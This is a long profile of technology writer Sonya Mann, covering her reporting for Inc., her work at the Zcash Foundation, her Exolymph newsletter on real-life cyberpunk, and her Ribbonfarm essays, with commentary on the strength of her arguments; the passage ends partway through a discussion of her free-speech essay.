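# Sonya Mann: technology journalist, essayist and writer of the Exolymph newsletter

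## Career: freelance writing, Inc. magazine and the Zcash Foundation

Sonya Mann is an American technology writer. She freelanced and then reported for the business magazine *Inc.* from its San Francisco bureau. In 2018 she moved to the Zcash Foundation, a nonprofit that supports a cryptocurrency built for private payments, to run its communications. Alongside these jobs, she edited the newsletter Exolymph and wrote essays for the blog Ribbonfarm. Nearly all of her dated public work is from between 2015 and 2019, and much of it concerns how computer networks affect the balance of power between individuals and large institutions.

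The clearest account of Mann's paid career is Roush (2018), *Mann leaves Inc. magazine for foundation*, a short notice published on 1 May 2018 by Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism. It reported that Mann had joined Inc. in February 2017, after freelancing on many of the same topics, and had left for the Zcash Foundation. One of her freelance clients was Mattermark, a company that sold data about startups. Mann recalled in *Bitcoin Buzz* that she wrote the article for Mattermark in February 2017, just as her editor, Alex Wilhelm, left Mattermark and she was hired by Inc. The story "got swallowed in the upheaval", and some months later she sent it to her newsletter's subscribers instead.

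Mann's email newsletter, Exolymph, covered real-life examples of themes from cyberpunk, a kind of science fiction in which advanced computing coexists with social breakdown and concentrated power. The Exolymph site lists her as founder, editor and main writer. An early issue, Exolymph (2016), dated 11 February, already listed cryptocurrency among her topics, along with surveillance and extreme inequality. The newsletter overlapped with her first months at Inc. and then stopped. Mann (2018), in *In Conclusion…*, told subscribers that it had been on hiatus since the previous summer, and the site has been frozen since 20 July 2019. Mann also wrote for Ribbonfarm, Venkatesh Rao's essay blog, which ran from 2007 to 2024 and published guest writers. Her first essay there had appeared by March 2017, and her author page also lists a piece on how communities handle fights over free speech.

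### Reporting for Inc.

At Inc., Mann covered the business side of technology. According to Roush, she wrote mainly about enterprise companies, which sell to other businesses; the sharing economy, in which people hire out cars, rooms or their own time through an app; and marketplaces that help people trade without setting up a conventional firm.

She had been there four weeks at most when Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power and storage, had a major outage. On 28 February 2017, a failure at its data center in Northern Virginia knocked offline many of the websites and apps that run on it. King (2017) reported in *Here’s Why Amazon’s Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week* that a typo caused the failure.

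Mann wrote two pieces about the outage for Inc. In the first she collected reactions from Twitter, which had stayed online, so idle tech workers could complain there. In the second she argued that AWS is not a monopoly and that regulators should not treat it as one. Her friend Adam Elkus replied that decentralized infrastructure had been a founding ideal of the internet. Mann discussed his point in Exolymph the same week. "Centralization wins because it's efficient", she wrote, though she thought hackers could still undo parts of it, as they do when they leak a database. Her conclusion, "It's impossible not to be at someone's mercy", was closer to Elkus's view than her Inc. argument might suggest.

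The two positions are compatible. Whether AWS is a monopoly depends largely on whether its customers could go elsewhere, and Microsoft and Google were both selling the same kind of service. Elkus's objection is about dependence. Even when three or four very large suppliers compete, one engineer's mistyped command can leave thousands of companies idle.

Mann returned to the subject of dependence in Exolymph after she had to read, for work, a manifesto on the future of cities by John Zimmer, co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft. Zimmer argued that streaming had made DVDs and CDs unnecessary and that car ownership would disappear in the same way. Mann agreed, but pointed out that people who own none of the equipment they use can lose access whenever the owner decides to cut them off, and may have little way to contest it. She quoted a concrete example from Lyft's own terms of service,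 in which riders had already agreed to arbitration and given up the right to go to court or join a class action.

### "Bitcoin Buzz"

Mann told her subscribers that the Mattermark article was "much more impersonal and newsy" than what she usually sent them. It is a conventional news report on an academic paper and includes an interview with one of the paper's authors and comments from several outsiders, two of whom had serious doubts.

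The paper was about whether media attention raises the price of a cryptocurrency. Jean-Philippe Vergne of the Ivey Business School and Sha Wang of the economics department, both at Western University in Ontario, had examined five cryptocurrencies, including Bitcoin. They found that when public interest in a coin rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), returns were 10% lower, after controlling for growth in the supply of coins and for liquidity, which is roughly how easily holders can buy and sell. They found no evidence that bad press in particular affected the price. Higher returns were associated with technical development. Mann introduced the problem with an imaginary coin, ExampleCoin. A reader might guess that favorable stories raise its price and unfavorable ones lower it, or that any publicity helps by reaching people who had never heard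 of it, but the results supported neither guess.

Mann quoted the 10% figure without saying whether returns fell by a tenth or by ten percentage points. A coin that would otherwise have gained 5% in a week would gain 4.5% in the first case and lose 5% in the second. She also said that Vergne and Wang had quantified public interest, but not how they had measured it.

Vergne and Wang suggested that the sign is negative because investors may see a sudden burst of attention as a warning that the price is about to become more volatile. Risk-averse investors will pay less for a riskier asset if its expected average return stays the same, so the price drops. They suggested that technical work has a positive effect because better security, new features and an active community of programmers make a coin more useful, and buyers pay for the expected usefulness.

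Vergne expanded on this second point in a phone interview. Nobody expects the US dollar or gold to acquire new features, but developers keep extending what a cryptocurrency can do. Vergne agreed that this implied newer coins with better technology should eventually overtake Bitcoin, and gave Ethereum as the example. Many people had expected Ethereum to pass Bitcoin in total market value, but confidence collapsed after attackers exploited The DAO, a prominent project built on Ethereum. Vergne thought Ethereum's code was so complex that it held far more flaws than people had imagined. This complicates the thesis somewhat, since the ambitious features meant to make Ethereum valuable had also made it fragile.

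Tony Arcieri, an engineer at the blockchain company Chain, hoped that the hype had peaked and that technical merit would start to dominate. Joon Ian Wong, a reporter at Quartz, was more doubtful. Wong agreed that technical progress raises a coin's value in the long run, but held that speculators still set the price and that media buzz strongly influences them. Wong compared this to a listed company, whose cash flow and balance sheet matter over the years while rumor and news move its shares day to day. If Wong was right, the study's weekly returns are a poor measure of technology's effect, and its finding that buzz hurts returns is surprising.

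Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher who had studied Bitcoin, rejected the paper. Branwen wrote to Mann on Reddit that the sample of coins was unrepresentative and redundant, and the period short and unrepresentative. Branwen also objected that the model ignored feedback between the variables and returns, and that Vergne and Wang had drawn causal conclusions that neither the model nor the data could support. The point about feedback is probably the most damaging, because a crash in the price can itself send people to look up a coin. High interest and low returns will then appear together even if publicity has no effect on the price. Branwen allowed that buzz might matter less than most people think, but added that the paper "doesn't affect my beliefs on the matter one bit".

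Mann concluded, without taking a side in the dispute over the statistics, that cryptocurrencies are technologies and that their code and the people who write it influence how the market behaves. This is a much weaker claim than Vergne and Wang's, and both Wong and Branwen could have accepted it. It was a reasonable conclusion for a reporter with one contested paper to go on.

### The Zcash Foundation

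"Bitcoin Buzz" briefly mentions Zcash. Parker Thompson, a partner at the startup platform AngelList, said the uses of Zcash and Ethereum were "still very speculative", but also believed that a popular consumer app built on one of these newer systems could wipe out Bitcoin's market value within six months. About a year later, Mann went to work for the Zcash Foundation, which supports the project.

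Bitcoin keeps a public ledger, in which anyone can see how much moved from one address to another. Zcash gives its users the option of shielded transactions, whose details only the sender and the receiver can read. The network still has to catch cheats without seeing the payment, so Zcash uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. According to ZKProof's *Zcash* (2021), each proof establishes that the values match, that the money already existed, that the payer has the authority to spend it, and that nobody has spent it before. Users can still disclose the data when they need to.

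The coin's founders set up the Foundation with a gift of 273,000 ZEC, the Zcash currency, according to Electric Coin Company's *Zooko and a new focus for Zcash resilience*. The Foundation's "about" page from Mann's time listed three employees: Josh Cincinnati, the executive director; Antonie Hodge, the operations director; and Mann, "Communications Manager for the Foundation and a former tech journalist". Hodge held the same post at Coin Center, a cryptocurrency think tank whose research director, Peter Van Valkenburgh, sat on the Foundation's board. Mann had interviewed Coin Center's Neeraj Agrawal as a reporter in 2017.

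What the job involved is visible in the bulletins she signed. Mann (2019), in *Zcash Foundation Monthly Update*, listed eleven dated items for May 2019 in a chatty tone ("Spoiler: The most exciting announcements are at the end"). Several concern things the Foundation paid for:

- a contest with more than $100,000 in prizes for speeding up the software that generates one type of zero-knowledge proof;
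- a series by Eric Wall on privacy and cryptocurrency for the Human Rights Foundation;
- research by the Open Money Initiative on how people in Venezuela use cryptocurrency.

The rest is news of the project. The Foundation had hired an engineer, Deirdre Connolly, to bring a version of Zcash written in the programming language Rust up to production quality. It had released a wallet, Zepio, which used shielded transactions by default, and its grants platform could now handle real money. Mann also passed on a conference remark by Van Valkenburgh, who did not want developers to maximize the value of Zcash: "I want them to build the best damn privacy coin ..." Vergne had told Mann two years before that better technology would also raise the price, but whether it did was not a concern for a nonprofit of this kind.

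The Foundation now maintains Zebra, a program that independently checks Zcash transactions, and has had no money from the Zcash development fund since November 2024, according to the community wiki ZecHub. It is funded by donations. On 20 October 2026, its board named David Campbell executive director.

### "Bitcoin at 10"

While at the Foundation, Mann returned to journalism at least once, for the libertarian magazine *Reason*. *Bitcoin at 10*, published on 31 August 2019, is her review of *Digital Cash* by Finn Brunton, who teaches in New York University's media department. Brunton argues that Bitcoin needed a story as well as good mathematics, and that fringe subcultures supplied it. The most important were the cypherpunks, who formed a movement in the late 1980s around the belief that cryptography could protect individuals from centralized power. Brunton also discusses gold bugs, advocates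 of floating cities, and the Extropians, who planned to have themselves frozen if the future came too slowly.

Mann called this argument "at once banal and profound". She thought it banal because people who spend years trying to take control of money from the state will naturally end up in odd company. She thought it profound because of the evidence that Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, had drawn on much earlier work and on like-minded programmers. Including herself in the group under study, she wrote that "we who are invested in digital cash" tend to be dreamers, cynical about existing systems and starry-eyed about what new money could fix. She thought the dreaming was useful as long as it led people to write code.

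She had two main complaints. Brunton was puzzled that gold bugs like Bitcoin, since they despise paper money for being backed only by promises. Mann answered that Bitcoin is backed by the energy that computers must spend to create coins and process transactions, a scheme known as proof of work. This stretches the word "backed", because nobody can redeem a bitcoin for electricity the way holders of gold-backed notes could redeem them for gold. The energy does make coins expensive to produce and the ledger expensive to attack. That may be enough to explain why gold bugs like Bitcoin, since gold is also scarce, expensive to extract and not backed by a promise.

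Her other complaint was that Brunton said too little about censorship. Technologists of the late twentieth century feared that electronic money would help the police respond to what people bought, log where they were, and reward or punish them for their behavior. Mann wrote that all of this had already happened under ordinary payment systems. Her examples were Gab, a social media site popular with the alt-right that struggled to keep any credit-card processor, and sex workers, including those working legally, who had trouble taking payments and keeping their finances secure. These cases show payment companies shutting people out, as the technologists had feared. She gave no examples involving the police or location tracking, so her evidence doesn't support the claim that all of it had happened. Still, she identified a real omission in a book about people who wanted money that no one could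 block.

Mann did not mention Zcash in the review, though the complaint about censorship is close to her employer's purpose. According to her author note at Reason, she "runs communications at the Zcash Foundation". The note is undated, but "Bitcoin at 10" is the only article listed with it, so 31 August 2019 is the latest confirmed date for any job of hers.

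## Exolymph: a newsletter about cyberpunk in real life

Mann based Exolymph on the premise, which she called "semi-uncontroversial", that her readers were already living in a version of the future imagined by cyberpunk fiction and needed to understand it. She liked the genre's gadgetry, but wrote in an early 2016 issue that its politics interested her more, because cyberpunk explores how technology makes differences in power between people grow faster.

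Mann modeled Exolymph on Stratechery, in which Ben Thompson takes trends at companies like Google and Amazon and projects them five, ten or twenty years ahead. She recalled in October 2016 that she had wanted to write a weirder version, about social power as well as business. She knew she couldn't manage even 500 words every time, so she planned each issue, or "dispatch", to last about as long as a morning coffee. The name joins "exo", meaning outer, to "lymph", a fluid of the immune system. In one of the first dispatches, Exolymph is also an imaginary party drug that people rub on their temples.

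The archive pages are undated, but the text of the dispatches indicates their dates fairly well. Exolymph began with "The Bleeding Edge" in December 2015. Mann wrote the following October that the newsletter would turn one in December, and another of the first eight posts mentions an upcoming Star Wars film, which opened on 18 December 2015. The last dispatch, "In Conclusion…", wishes readers a happy 2018. The archive has 28 pages, with nine posts on a full page, or about 250 posts in all.

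A rough count of posts shows that Mann published less often over time. Her topic list of 11 February 2016 was about the 56th post, so she was then publishing five or six times a week. She averaged between three and four posts a week over the next eight months, and about two from late October 2016 until the following summer.

### The topic list

The list has thirteen topics under three headings. "Humanity" covers changes to the body and mind, such as implants and tracking one's own health data, as well as AI and robots that look like people. "Environment" includes virtual worlds, climate change and the automation of work. "Government & Power" includes surveillance, extreme inequality, cryptocurrency, corporate power and the industries that profit from war and prisons. Exolymph added six more topics suggested by a reader, Webster Wade, including 3D printing and the sharing economy. As an afterthought,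 Mann mentioned food replacements like Soylent.

This is nearly useless as a definition of cyberpunk, since almost any story about technology would qualify. It made more sense as a brief for someone who had to fill an issue most weekdays. Mann admitted she hadn't covered all the topics yet and thought a list might help.

### How an issue was made

Most dispatches started from something Mann had just read. One from July 2016 was about the arrest of DeRay McKesson, a Black Lives Matter activist, in Baton Rouge. Mann pointed out that McKesson was wearing a shirt created by Twitter's in-house diversity group and had broadcast the arrest on Periscope, an app that Twitter owned. She contrasted this with the company's staffing, since black people made up 2% of its US employees but 6.7% of Bay Area residents. She found it strange that a radical movement recruiting on Twitter had incentives that aligned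 at all with those of a business trying to sell advertising.

That September the security researcher Bruce Schneier reported that companies running basic parts of the internet were facing larger and more methodical denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic until it fails. Each wave began at the strength where the last had stopped, as if someone were looking for the breaking point. Schneier suspected Russia or China. Mann replied that she would have been more surprised to hear that nobody was trying. She doubted that a state would knock out these systems outside a war, and compared the ability to do so to nuclear weapons, which governments want their enemies to know about but would rather not fire. She warned readers that she was no expert on national security. The comparison is imperfect because a deterrent works only if the other side knows who holds it, and these attackers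 were hiding their identity.

Some issues of Exolymph had hardly any commentary. One from February 2016 strung together four quotations, on crowdfunding, online space, social media and government surveillance. Mann compared the method to writing a very short essay in other people's words. She ended by asking readers how visible they wanted to be on the open web.

Some issues also started with artwork. Around June 2016 Mann wrote about Samuel Capper's *The Fat Man*, a portrait of an obese man with a robotic arm. She noticed that artists usually give cyborgs the bodies of models, whereas Capper's picture implied a future with sophisticated body modifications in which the pressure to be thin had either gone or stopped mattering. On a bad day she skipped the criticism, and one issue from about December 2016 consists of ten pictures and an apology for missing the day before. Exolymph also had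 a companion Tumblr and a separate category for images.

Mann decided at the outset not to make Exolymph a newsletter of links, partly because so many already existed and partly because she found them stressful as a subscriber. She made an exception one Wednesday in late January 2017, when she sent links to ten articles with a few lines on each. They included an investigation into who had built a destructive botnet, a piece on fraudsters who billed Uber for fake rides, and a report on Silicon Valley billionaires buying refuges in New Zealand.

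### Interviews and fiction

The interviews gave Mann material she could not get by reading the news. The posts she tagged as interviews fill three archive pages, so there are between 19 and 27 of them. In one of the first, from December 2015, she telephoned Derek Arnold, a Minnesota programmer whose Twitter account automatically posted recolored stills from obscure security cameras. Scrolling through it, she felt the world looked abandoned. Arnold told her the melancholy was unintended. He had picked cameras unlikely to show people, and deleted any picture that showed a face too clearly, to avoid invading anyone's privacy.

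Around June 2016, Mann used Tumblr's chat to interview the anonymous curator of Civilization Fiction, a Tumblr blog of futuristic cityscapes. The curator had been collecting such pictures for five years and looked for ones that gave the feeling of being slightly lost in a huge city. The blog's motto called for the return of optimistic science fiction, so Mann asked whether the curator was optimistic about the real world. "I'm afraid not", the curator answered, explaining that the internet could educate and connect people everywhere but seemed to carry mostly selfies, pornography and marketing.

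Later that summer she exchanged Twitter messages with Breakmaster Cylinder, the pseudonymous musician behind the theme tunes of the podcast *Reply All*. As a child, Breakmaster Cylinder had made collages by copying music from one tape deck to another a second at a time. Mann suggested that anonymity might be good for business. The musician agreed that it probably helped, but mainly didn't want to be "out there". In the most revealing answer, about getting worse with age, Breakmaster Cylinder said that none of the bands they had loved twenty years earlier were still good, and that writing background music for other people's projects might water down their own work too. The interview is good despite its thin link to cyberpunk (the musician wore a helmet and had once wired a baseball glove into a drum machine).

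Mann's fiction usually describes a situation and stops. In "Chekhov's Katana", from early 2016, a traveler with a stolen identity tries to buy water at a smugglers' camp. Her sword sends a security prompt to her phone and goes blunt if she doesn't enter a passphrase within ten minutes. A man threatens her, she fills her bottle, and she jogs back to her broken-down car. Mann explained below the story that she wanted to convey a world people might one day inhabit, then added that maybe she was "just a lazy storyteller".

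The two-part story "Neural Fintech", from about September 2016, drew more replies than anything else she had asked readers about. Sasha, who is short of money, agrees to let a company called Centripath use her spare brain capacity to mine cryptocurrency. When she asks the recruiter what it pays, he says they must test her first. The nurse sends her to a case manager, who explains that she will get about 5% of the yield, which might cover half the monthly fees for a small living pod. By then she has signed the forms and spent hours in tests, and she goes ahead. Without mentioning inequality, the story shows how a company can use a person's need for money and the time she has already spent to get her to accept a poor offer.

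In a shorter Exolymph piece from around March 2016, Mann imagines personality traits as software plug-ins. One of them adds eight IQ points for free, on condition that the user loves Coca-Cola. Users know exactly why they love it and still do. Anyone who wants their old taste in drinks back has to give up the added intelligence. The piece describes the bargain behind advertising-funded software more sharply than most of her commentary does. Alex Irwin supplied the Coca-Cola example and the idea for "Neural Fintech".

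### Readers, contributors and money

Mann had 596 readers in October 2016. She considered this small by internet standards, but it was the largest audience that had ever followed her consistently. The readers were unusually active. Around the end of February 2016, she opened a Slack group called Cyberpunk Futurism, and some members were still using it in October, when they watched a presidential debate together.

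Some readers' replies improved the newsletter. In July 2016 a Miami judge dismissed money-laundering charges on the ground that bitcoin was not money. Mann objected that state backing is a modern habit and not part of what makes something money. She also wrote that money had grown out of barter. A reader, Greg Shuflin, referred her to the anthropologist David Graeber, who argues that credit and money came before barter, and she added a long note saying so. Her main point still held, because she had also cited the period from 1837 to 1866, when American banks, railroads and even churches issued their own notes.

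In late 2016, Mann proposed in Exolymph what she called a "messy hypothesis" that people talk on four levels: to be friendly, to show which tribe they belong to, to discuss facts, and to discuss the discussion itself. She put fake news on the tribal level, as a kind of signaling. A reader, Greg Juhn, replied that "signaling" sounded too benign, like birds chirping, when fake news was a rallying cry for attacking the other side. Mann printed his reply below her own text.

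She also published guest writers. Two essayists, Way Spurr-Chen and Ken Rodriguez, and a short-story writer, Pythagorx, had appeared by February 2016. The most substantial guest pieces came near the end. Mike Dank, a veteran of hacking groups, described asking the FBI for any file it held on him. It replied that it could find no main records, but would neither confirm nor deny that he was on a watch list. John Ohno wrote about the Macintosh that Jef Raskin was designing before Steve Jobs took over the project. Users would have moved through documents by typing a search instead of using a mouse, and could have written a program inside a document and run it from there. Ohno argued that small accidents had decided which kind of computer survived.

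Mann edited her guests lightly, which didn't always serve them well. In an email she published, Thomas Vallance claimed that Japan had a more powerful economy than China, though China's output was by then more than twice as large. Mann let the claim stand and followed it with a guess at what he had meant.

Readers supported Exolymph financially through Patreon, a site for regular donations, where a $10 reward let a backer choose the subject of a dispatch. Beau Gunderson used it to ask how a cyberpunk world affects self-determination. Bret Bernhoft became the first sponsor around June 2016, to promote a fictional character, a future police officer with implants. Mann published no income figures.

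### Quick, candid and often unfinished

Writing this fast suited a subject that changed weekly and let Mann be frank about what she didn't know. It also meant that many dispatches stop just as the argument starts. In one on privacy, she explains why she had given up the view that innocent people have nothing to hide, doubts whether privacy should be a legal right, asks what the takeaway is, and answers, "I'm not sure." In another, on the "precariat" (people with neither savings nor secure work), she quotes a dictionary blog and a newspaper column on globalization, then tells readers that she has no particular insights beyond that. Both dispatches take most of their evidence from other people and lack the conclusion that would have been Mann's contribution.

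Mann could carry an argument through when she had a firm view. Around May 2016 she criticized The DAO, an investment fund whose members would vote on where to put its money under rules enforced by software. She began by saying that everyone else had already put it better, and she relied heavily on the columnist Matt Levine. She argued that people cannot write a contract that foresees every dispute, so they will always need someone to settle the ones it missed. In June, an exploit took about $50 million from the fund and shook confidence in Ethereum. The code had allowed it, so people could not rely on the code to decide whether it was theft.

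### "A Shift in the Wind" and the end of the newsletter

By October 2016 Mann was wondering whether she had said everything she wanted to say, and she asked for ideas. Michael Dempsey, a reader, suggested taking one concept a week and describing its best, worst and cyberpunk outcomes, so that she wouldn't always be negative. She tried this immediately with modern empires. Her best case was close to the existing order, provided that trade deals survived and workers could move more freely across borders. She assumed that Hillary Clinton was overwhelmingly likely to win the presidency. When the cyberpunk installment was due on 27 October, she mostly quoted from and linked to "The Cyberpunk Sensibility", her new essay for Ribbonfarm. After the election Mann posted her reaction on her personal website, since Exolymph was "not a politics newsletter", and later that month she admitted that the events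 of 2016 had thoroughly misled her.

The larger change came in April 2017. In "A Shift in the Wind", Mann wrote that "Cyberpunk is now" had been exciting a year earlier but had come to feel banal. The mainstream press was covering the same themes, and other blogs were doing it better. An essay by David Auerbach had given her a new subject. Auerbach divided American culture into an overculture, which read about the message board 4chan in the news, and an underculture, which used it. Mann wanted to study movement between the two, and listed nine questions, such as who can cross over and whether their messages change on the way.

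This was a narrower and more promising brief than the topic list, but only two of the eight later posts pursue it. One is about Pepe the Frog, a comic-book character the alt-right had adopted. His creator, Matt Furie, had just killed him off, and Mann predicted that people online would ignore the character's death. In the other, she considers class prejudice on a pornographic forum and doesn't reach a settled opinion. By about June she was telling subscribers that she sat down to write and felt she had nothing to say. She blamed her full-time reporting job, which required far more writing than freelancing had, and paused Patreon so that supporters would not pay while she wasn't publishing.

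Readers told her to take a break, and several said they would be happy with links. She sent a little more, including Ohno's essay, before the newsletter lapsed. In the closing dispatch of early 2018, Mann wrote that she should have ended the newsletter when she tried to change direction. She moved the subscribers to her personal mailing list and promised to send updates on her own work at most once a month.

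## Essays on internet culture and community rules

Mann's dispatches often stopped before the argument was finished, but she had more room at Ribbonfarm, whose contributor guidelines, *Write For Us*, asked for at least 1,500 words and said that posts often ran to 3,000 or 4,000. In *Ribbonfarm Resurrected*, Rao recalled opening the blog to guest posts around 2011. Some guests wrote once, while "residents" wrote a series of four or five related pieces, and both received small fees. According to Ribbonfarm's *Semi-Annual Roundup 2017*, eight new contributors and three returning ones joined the two regulars, Rao and Sarah Perry, in 2016. Mann was presumably one of the eight. Rao and Perry also ran a paid writing course, mainly to find regular contributors, according to *One Weird Longform Trick...on the Blockchain!* (2017).

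Mann's author page, *About Sonya Mann*, lists four essays published between October 2016 and May 2017. She put some longer work on her personal website, including "Practical Nootropics; Political Brainhacking", which she recommended in Exolymph to anyone interested in "applied transhumanism". It was her first sponsored post, and she asked subscribers whether they were proud of her or thought she was a sellout.

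### Cyberpunk as a lens

*The Cyberpunk Sensibility* came out on 27 October 2016. Mann told Exolymph subscribers that it laid out the philosophy she had been developing in the newsletter for almost a year. She was more careful in the essay than she had been in stating the newsletter's premise. She called cyberpunk "the map, not the territory" and wrote that people can usefully look at the world through a cyberpunk lens, but that this doesn't make it a cyberpunk world.

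Mann thought the lens worked in two stages. First, something exotic, such as a robot guard patrolling a shopping mall, makes a person notice how far computing has reached into ordinary life. The person can then ask how computers have changed duller subjects, like commerce or the way subcultures form. Her own answer was that they change who has power over whom. Computers do arithmetic and make perfect copies very quickly, so one person can now do what used to take an organization, although organizations have computers too.

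One of her examples was a Twitter account under the name Neil Turner that posted white supremacist commentary. Its operator gained more than 20,000 followers by using a bot to reply to Donald Trump's and Hillary Clinton's tweets before anyone else could.

Black Lives Matter protesters gained a different advantage. They could spread video of a police killing nationwide at once and dominate the news. The police could still lock people up, but they could now also pick out important targets from a crowd. The company Geofeedia collected social media data to help police locate protesters. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter cut off its access, but Mann pointed out that similar tools remained. She also cited a Georgetown Law report on live face recognition from street cameras, a technology that at least five major police departments had bought, claimed to run or expressed written interest in buying.

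In the Geofeedia case, both individuals and the state depended on the platforms, which makes it more complicated than a contest between the two. After a police officer shot Philando Castile, his girlfriend streamed video of him bleeding. Facebook took the video down, then called the removal a glitch when people protested. Mann asked how many other videos had disappeared without anyone making a fuss. She didn't follow this up, though it suggests that the companies had more control over the contest than either the protesters or the police.

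Her other main case was Silk Road, an online drug market that Ross Ulbricht ran under the name Dread Pirate Roberts. For years Ulbricht hid his identity with bitcoin and Tor, software that conceals an internet user's location. But he had first advertised the market under a screen name that led back to him, and an IRS agent working with the FBI found it by comparing usernames in old forum posts. Mann presented this as government manpower defeating a man who had not been savvy enough. By her own account, though, it took only one agent to find the clue. Ulbricht was exposed mainly because the forums had kept his posts, which supports her point about computers and copying better than her point about manpower.

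Mann conceded that none of these struggles was new. Police had hunted gangsters in the 1920s, and the FBI had interfered with the Black Panthers. She claimed only that computers made it all easier. She applied the same reasoning to business, borrowing Ben Thompson's idea that the internet removes friction. If any company can reach any customer, every customer can choose the same company, and one winner takes most of the market. She thought this was usually good on balance, and added that Amazon and Facebook were not pure monopolies. Four months later, at Inc., she made much the same allowance for Amazon's cloud business.

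She also warned readers that the lens is cynical, that using it means expecting the worst of people, and that it "can drive the mind toward paranoia". She had received some disturbing emails from people who may have taken it too far. More generally, she called mental models the enemy of complexity, since they save effort by leaving things out.

Several commenters thought she had left out too much. One, JK Mann, asked what cyberpunk's essential elements were and, if it was a model of reality, what the model looked like. Another, Cullen, told her she had written only half the article. Sonya Mann asked what was missing and said she planned to return to the subject.

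The complaint is fair, because early in the essay she says that cyberpunk has no specific hypothesis or clearly defined rules, and later she says that it has "a lot of predictive power". A loose collection of themes can suggest which subjects to watch without predicting what will happen. Her only example of a prediction that came true is a remark that science fiction writers had foreseen information warfare.

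In the comments, Rao supplied one of the missing elements. The heroes of older science fiction, such as Isaac Asimov's, usually work within institutions that deserve their trust. Rao suggested that cyberpunk reverses this and sends hackers and outsiders through many of the same plots. This would explain why Mann's cases so often set a lone operator or a crowd against an institution, and also why they are paranoid, since anyone who adopts the cyberpunk lens takes on its distrust of institutions.

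### The missing antiheroine

Cullen added that cyberpunk relies on antiheroes, and Rao agreed. Mann's next essay, *The Antiheroine Unveiled* (19 January 2017), was also about antiheroes, though it had little to do with computers. In it, she asked why there are so few antiheroines when women are about half the human race.

Mann defines an antihero as a subversive, likeable character who does some really bad things and some really admirable ones. Her favorite example is Han Solo in *Star Wars*. When writers give the same role to a woman, as Stieg Larsson did with Lisbeth Salander, Mann calls the character a female antihero and considers her an echo of the male pattern. An antiheroine, in Mann's sense, has to relate to the traditional female lead as the antihero relates to the hero.

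Mann therefore had to decide who the traditional female lead was. She drew on Haley Thurston's *The Heroine's Journey* (2015), another Ribbonfarm essay, which observes that stories test a heroine's endurance for its own sake. Penelope, who waits for Odysseus for most of the *Odyssey*, is the model. Mann settled on the damsel in distress, who is passive, tragic and entirely virtuous. A damsel who is still passive but no longer virtuous becomes what Mann calls the "maladjusted party girl", who drinks too much, manipulates people and lets them down, but does most of the damage to herself. Mann had considered the femme fatale but rejected her, partly because that character plans her seductions too carefully and partly because she can turn out to be anything from a damsel in disguise to a villain.

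The two characters also develop in opposite directions. The antihero begins closed off and finds something he cares about more than himself, while the antiheroine puts everything else ahead of her own well-being and has to learn to love herself.

A commenter called Max objected that self-love is the dark side of female nature and that the feminine virtue is motherhood. This assumes a view of women that Mann had no reason to accept. TrivialGravitas made the better objection that heroes and antiheroes solve problems, whereas other people solve the damsel's problems and apparently the antiheroine's too. If so, Mann's antiheroine is just a troubled damsel.

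Her ending is a partial answer, since nobody else can teach the antiheroine to look after herself, but few of her examples reach that ending. Most are singers, such as Lana Del Rey and Tove Lo, who offer a persona and a mood but little plot. Edie Sedgwick, whom Mann had cited as an example of the type in an earlier essay for Bustle, died at 28. Mann also told a commenter that the "manic pixie dream girl" of romantic films often counts as an antiheroine but usually isn't the main character. The type is easy to recognize, but Mann has little evidence that it leads to recovery. A reader named Kyle recommended the television series *Fleabag*, which at least has such a woman as its main character, and Mann put it on her list.

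### Being wrong about the election

Mann returned to cyberpunk in *Sanity on the Weird Timeline* (14 March 2017), by which time seeing the world that way was wearing her down. She retold recent news as a dystopian plot, including the killing of an exiled prince by two women, one of them in an "LOL" shirt. Then she noticed that she could just as easily make the same events sound ridiculous. Everything felt strange either way. That feeling had become normal, and she wanted to know whether it was safe to live like that.

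The question came out of the 2016 presidential election. Mann had been certain that Trump could not win. She had looked at the polls, which she thought were not very wrong, but had relied mainly on her intuition about other Americans. That intuition came from a sample she hadn't known was unrepresentative. She quoted the blogger Sarah Constantin, who had written just after the vote that if reality looks weird, "our stories about it are wrong". Constantin considered this dangerous, and Mann agreed.

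Mann started reading people she disagreed with. This broadened the range of views she understood but left her unsure about policy, human nature and how she ought to behave in society. Even before this essay, she had found the volume of other people's opinions hard to take. In "The Internet of LOUD", a 2016 Exolymph dispatch, she complained of "constant ambient wrongness" online. She wrote that she knew she must be wrong about some things but still felt that all her firm opinions were correct.

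In the essay, Mann describes two ways of filtering information. People can limit what they take in, by reading only certain writers or watching one channel, or they can take in everything and use mental models to interpret it. Mann had mostly limited what she took in until the election, and had mostly relied on models since. The new method made her anxious because she had built her models from her earlier, filtered reading.

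Her solution combines two ideas. The first is "meta-rationality", which she took from the writer David Chapman and which means treating ways of thinking as systems that a person can move between. A commenter she quotes illustrates it with an argument about the death of Michael Brown in Ferguson, in which one person reasons from social justice and the other from individual responsibility. Most people in such an argument don't notice the two systems, but someone who does can try each and may find one more useful without being able to prove it right. The second idea is *Fingerspitzengefühl*, German for "fingertip feeling", which means an expert's quick instinct. Her example came from Taylor Pearson, who at first needed four or five minutes to work a bad apartment lock and later only a few seconds.

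Mann thought it unsafe to marvel at how absurd everything is and stop there, but safe, though uncomfortable, to keep switching between viewpoints and develop a feel for them through experience. She added that truth is not objective, that every paradigm is true through its own lens, and that certainty therefore stops mattering.

This last step doesn't fit the rest of the essay. Mann began with a plain mistake about who would win an election, and changing lenses doesn't make that prediction correct. The lock is also an awkward example, because Pearson got better through many attempts in which the door either opened or didn't, while presidential elections give that sort of feedback once every four years.

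Rao made a related point in the comments, distinguishing between choosing which facts to present and inventing new ones. Names, dates and thermometer readings are facts, even if people can argue about how they were measured. Rao admired Agatha Christie's detectives for picking out the facts in everyone's story. This approach would keep most of what Mann wanted from switching viewpoints without giving up on being right. DensityDuck, another commenter, thought she was overcomplicating the problem, and said that voters disliked both candidates and that Clinton had neglected the Rust Belt. Even if that explains the result, it does not explain why Mann had been so sure of the opposite, which was what worried her.

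### Content and process

Two months later Mann applied the switching method to fights over free speech. *Arguing About How the World Should Burn*, published on 16 May 2017, is the best of the four essays and drew the most useful replies. She argues that people have two main ideas of how to govern a community: judge whether a person's views and aims are right (the content approach), or apply the same rules to everyone, whatever they believe (the process approach). Mann sums this up as correctness against fairness, and more loosely as ends against means, though she admits that the second version is imperfect because supporters of the process approach also care about ends and think that fair rules lead to better ends.

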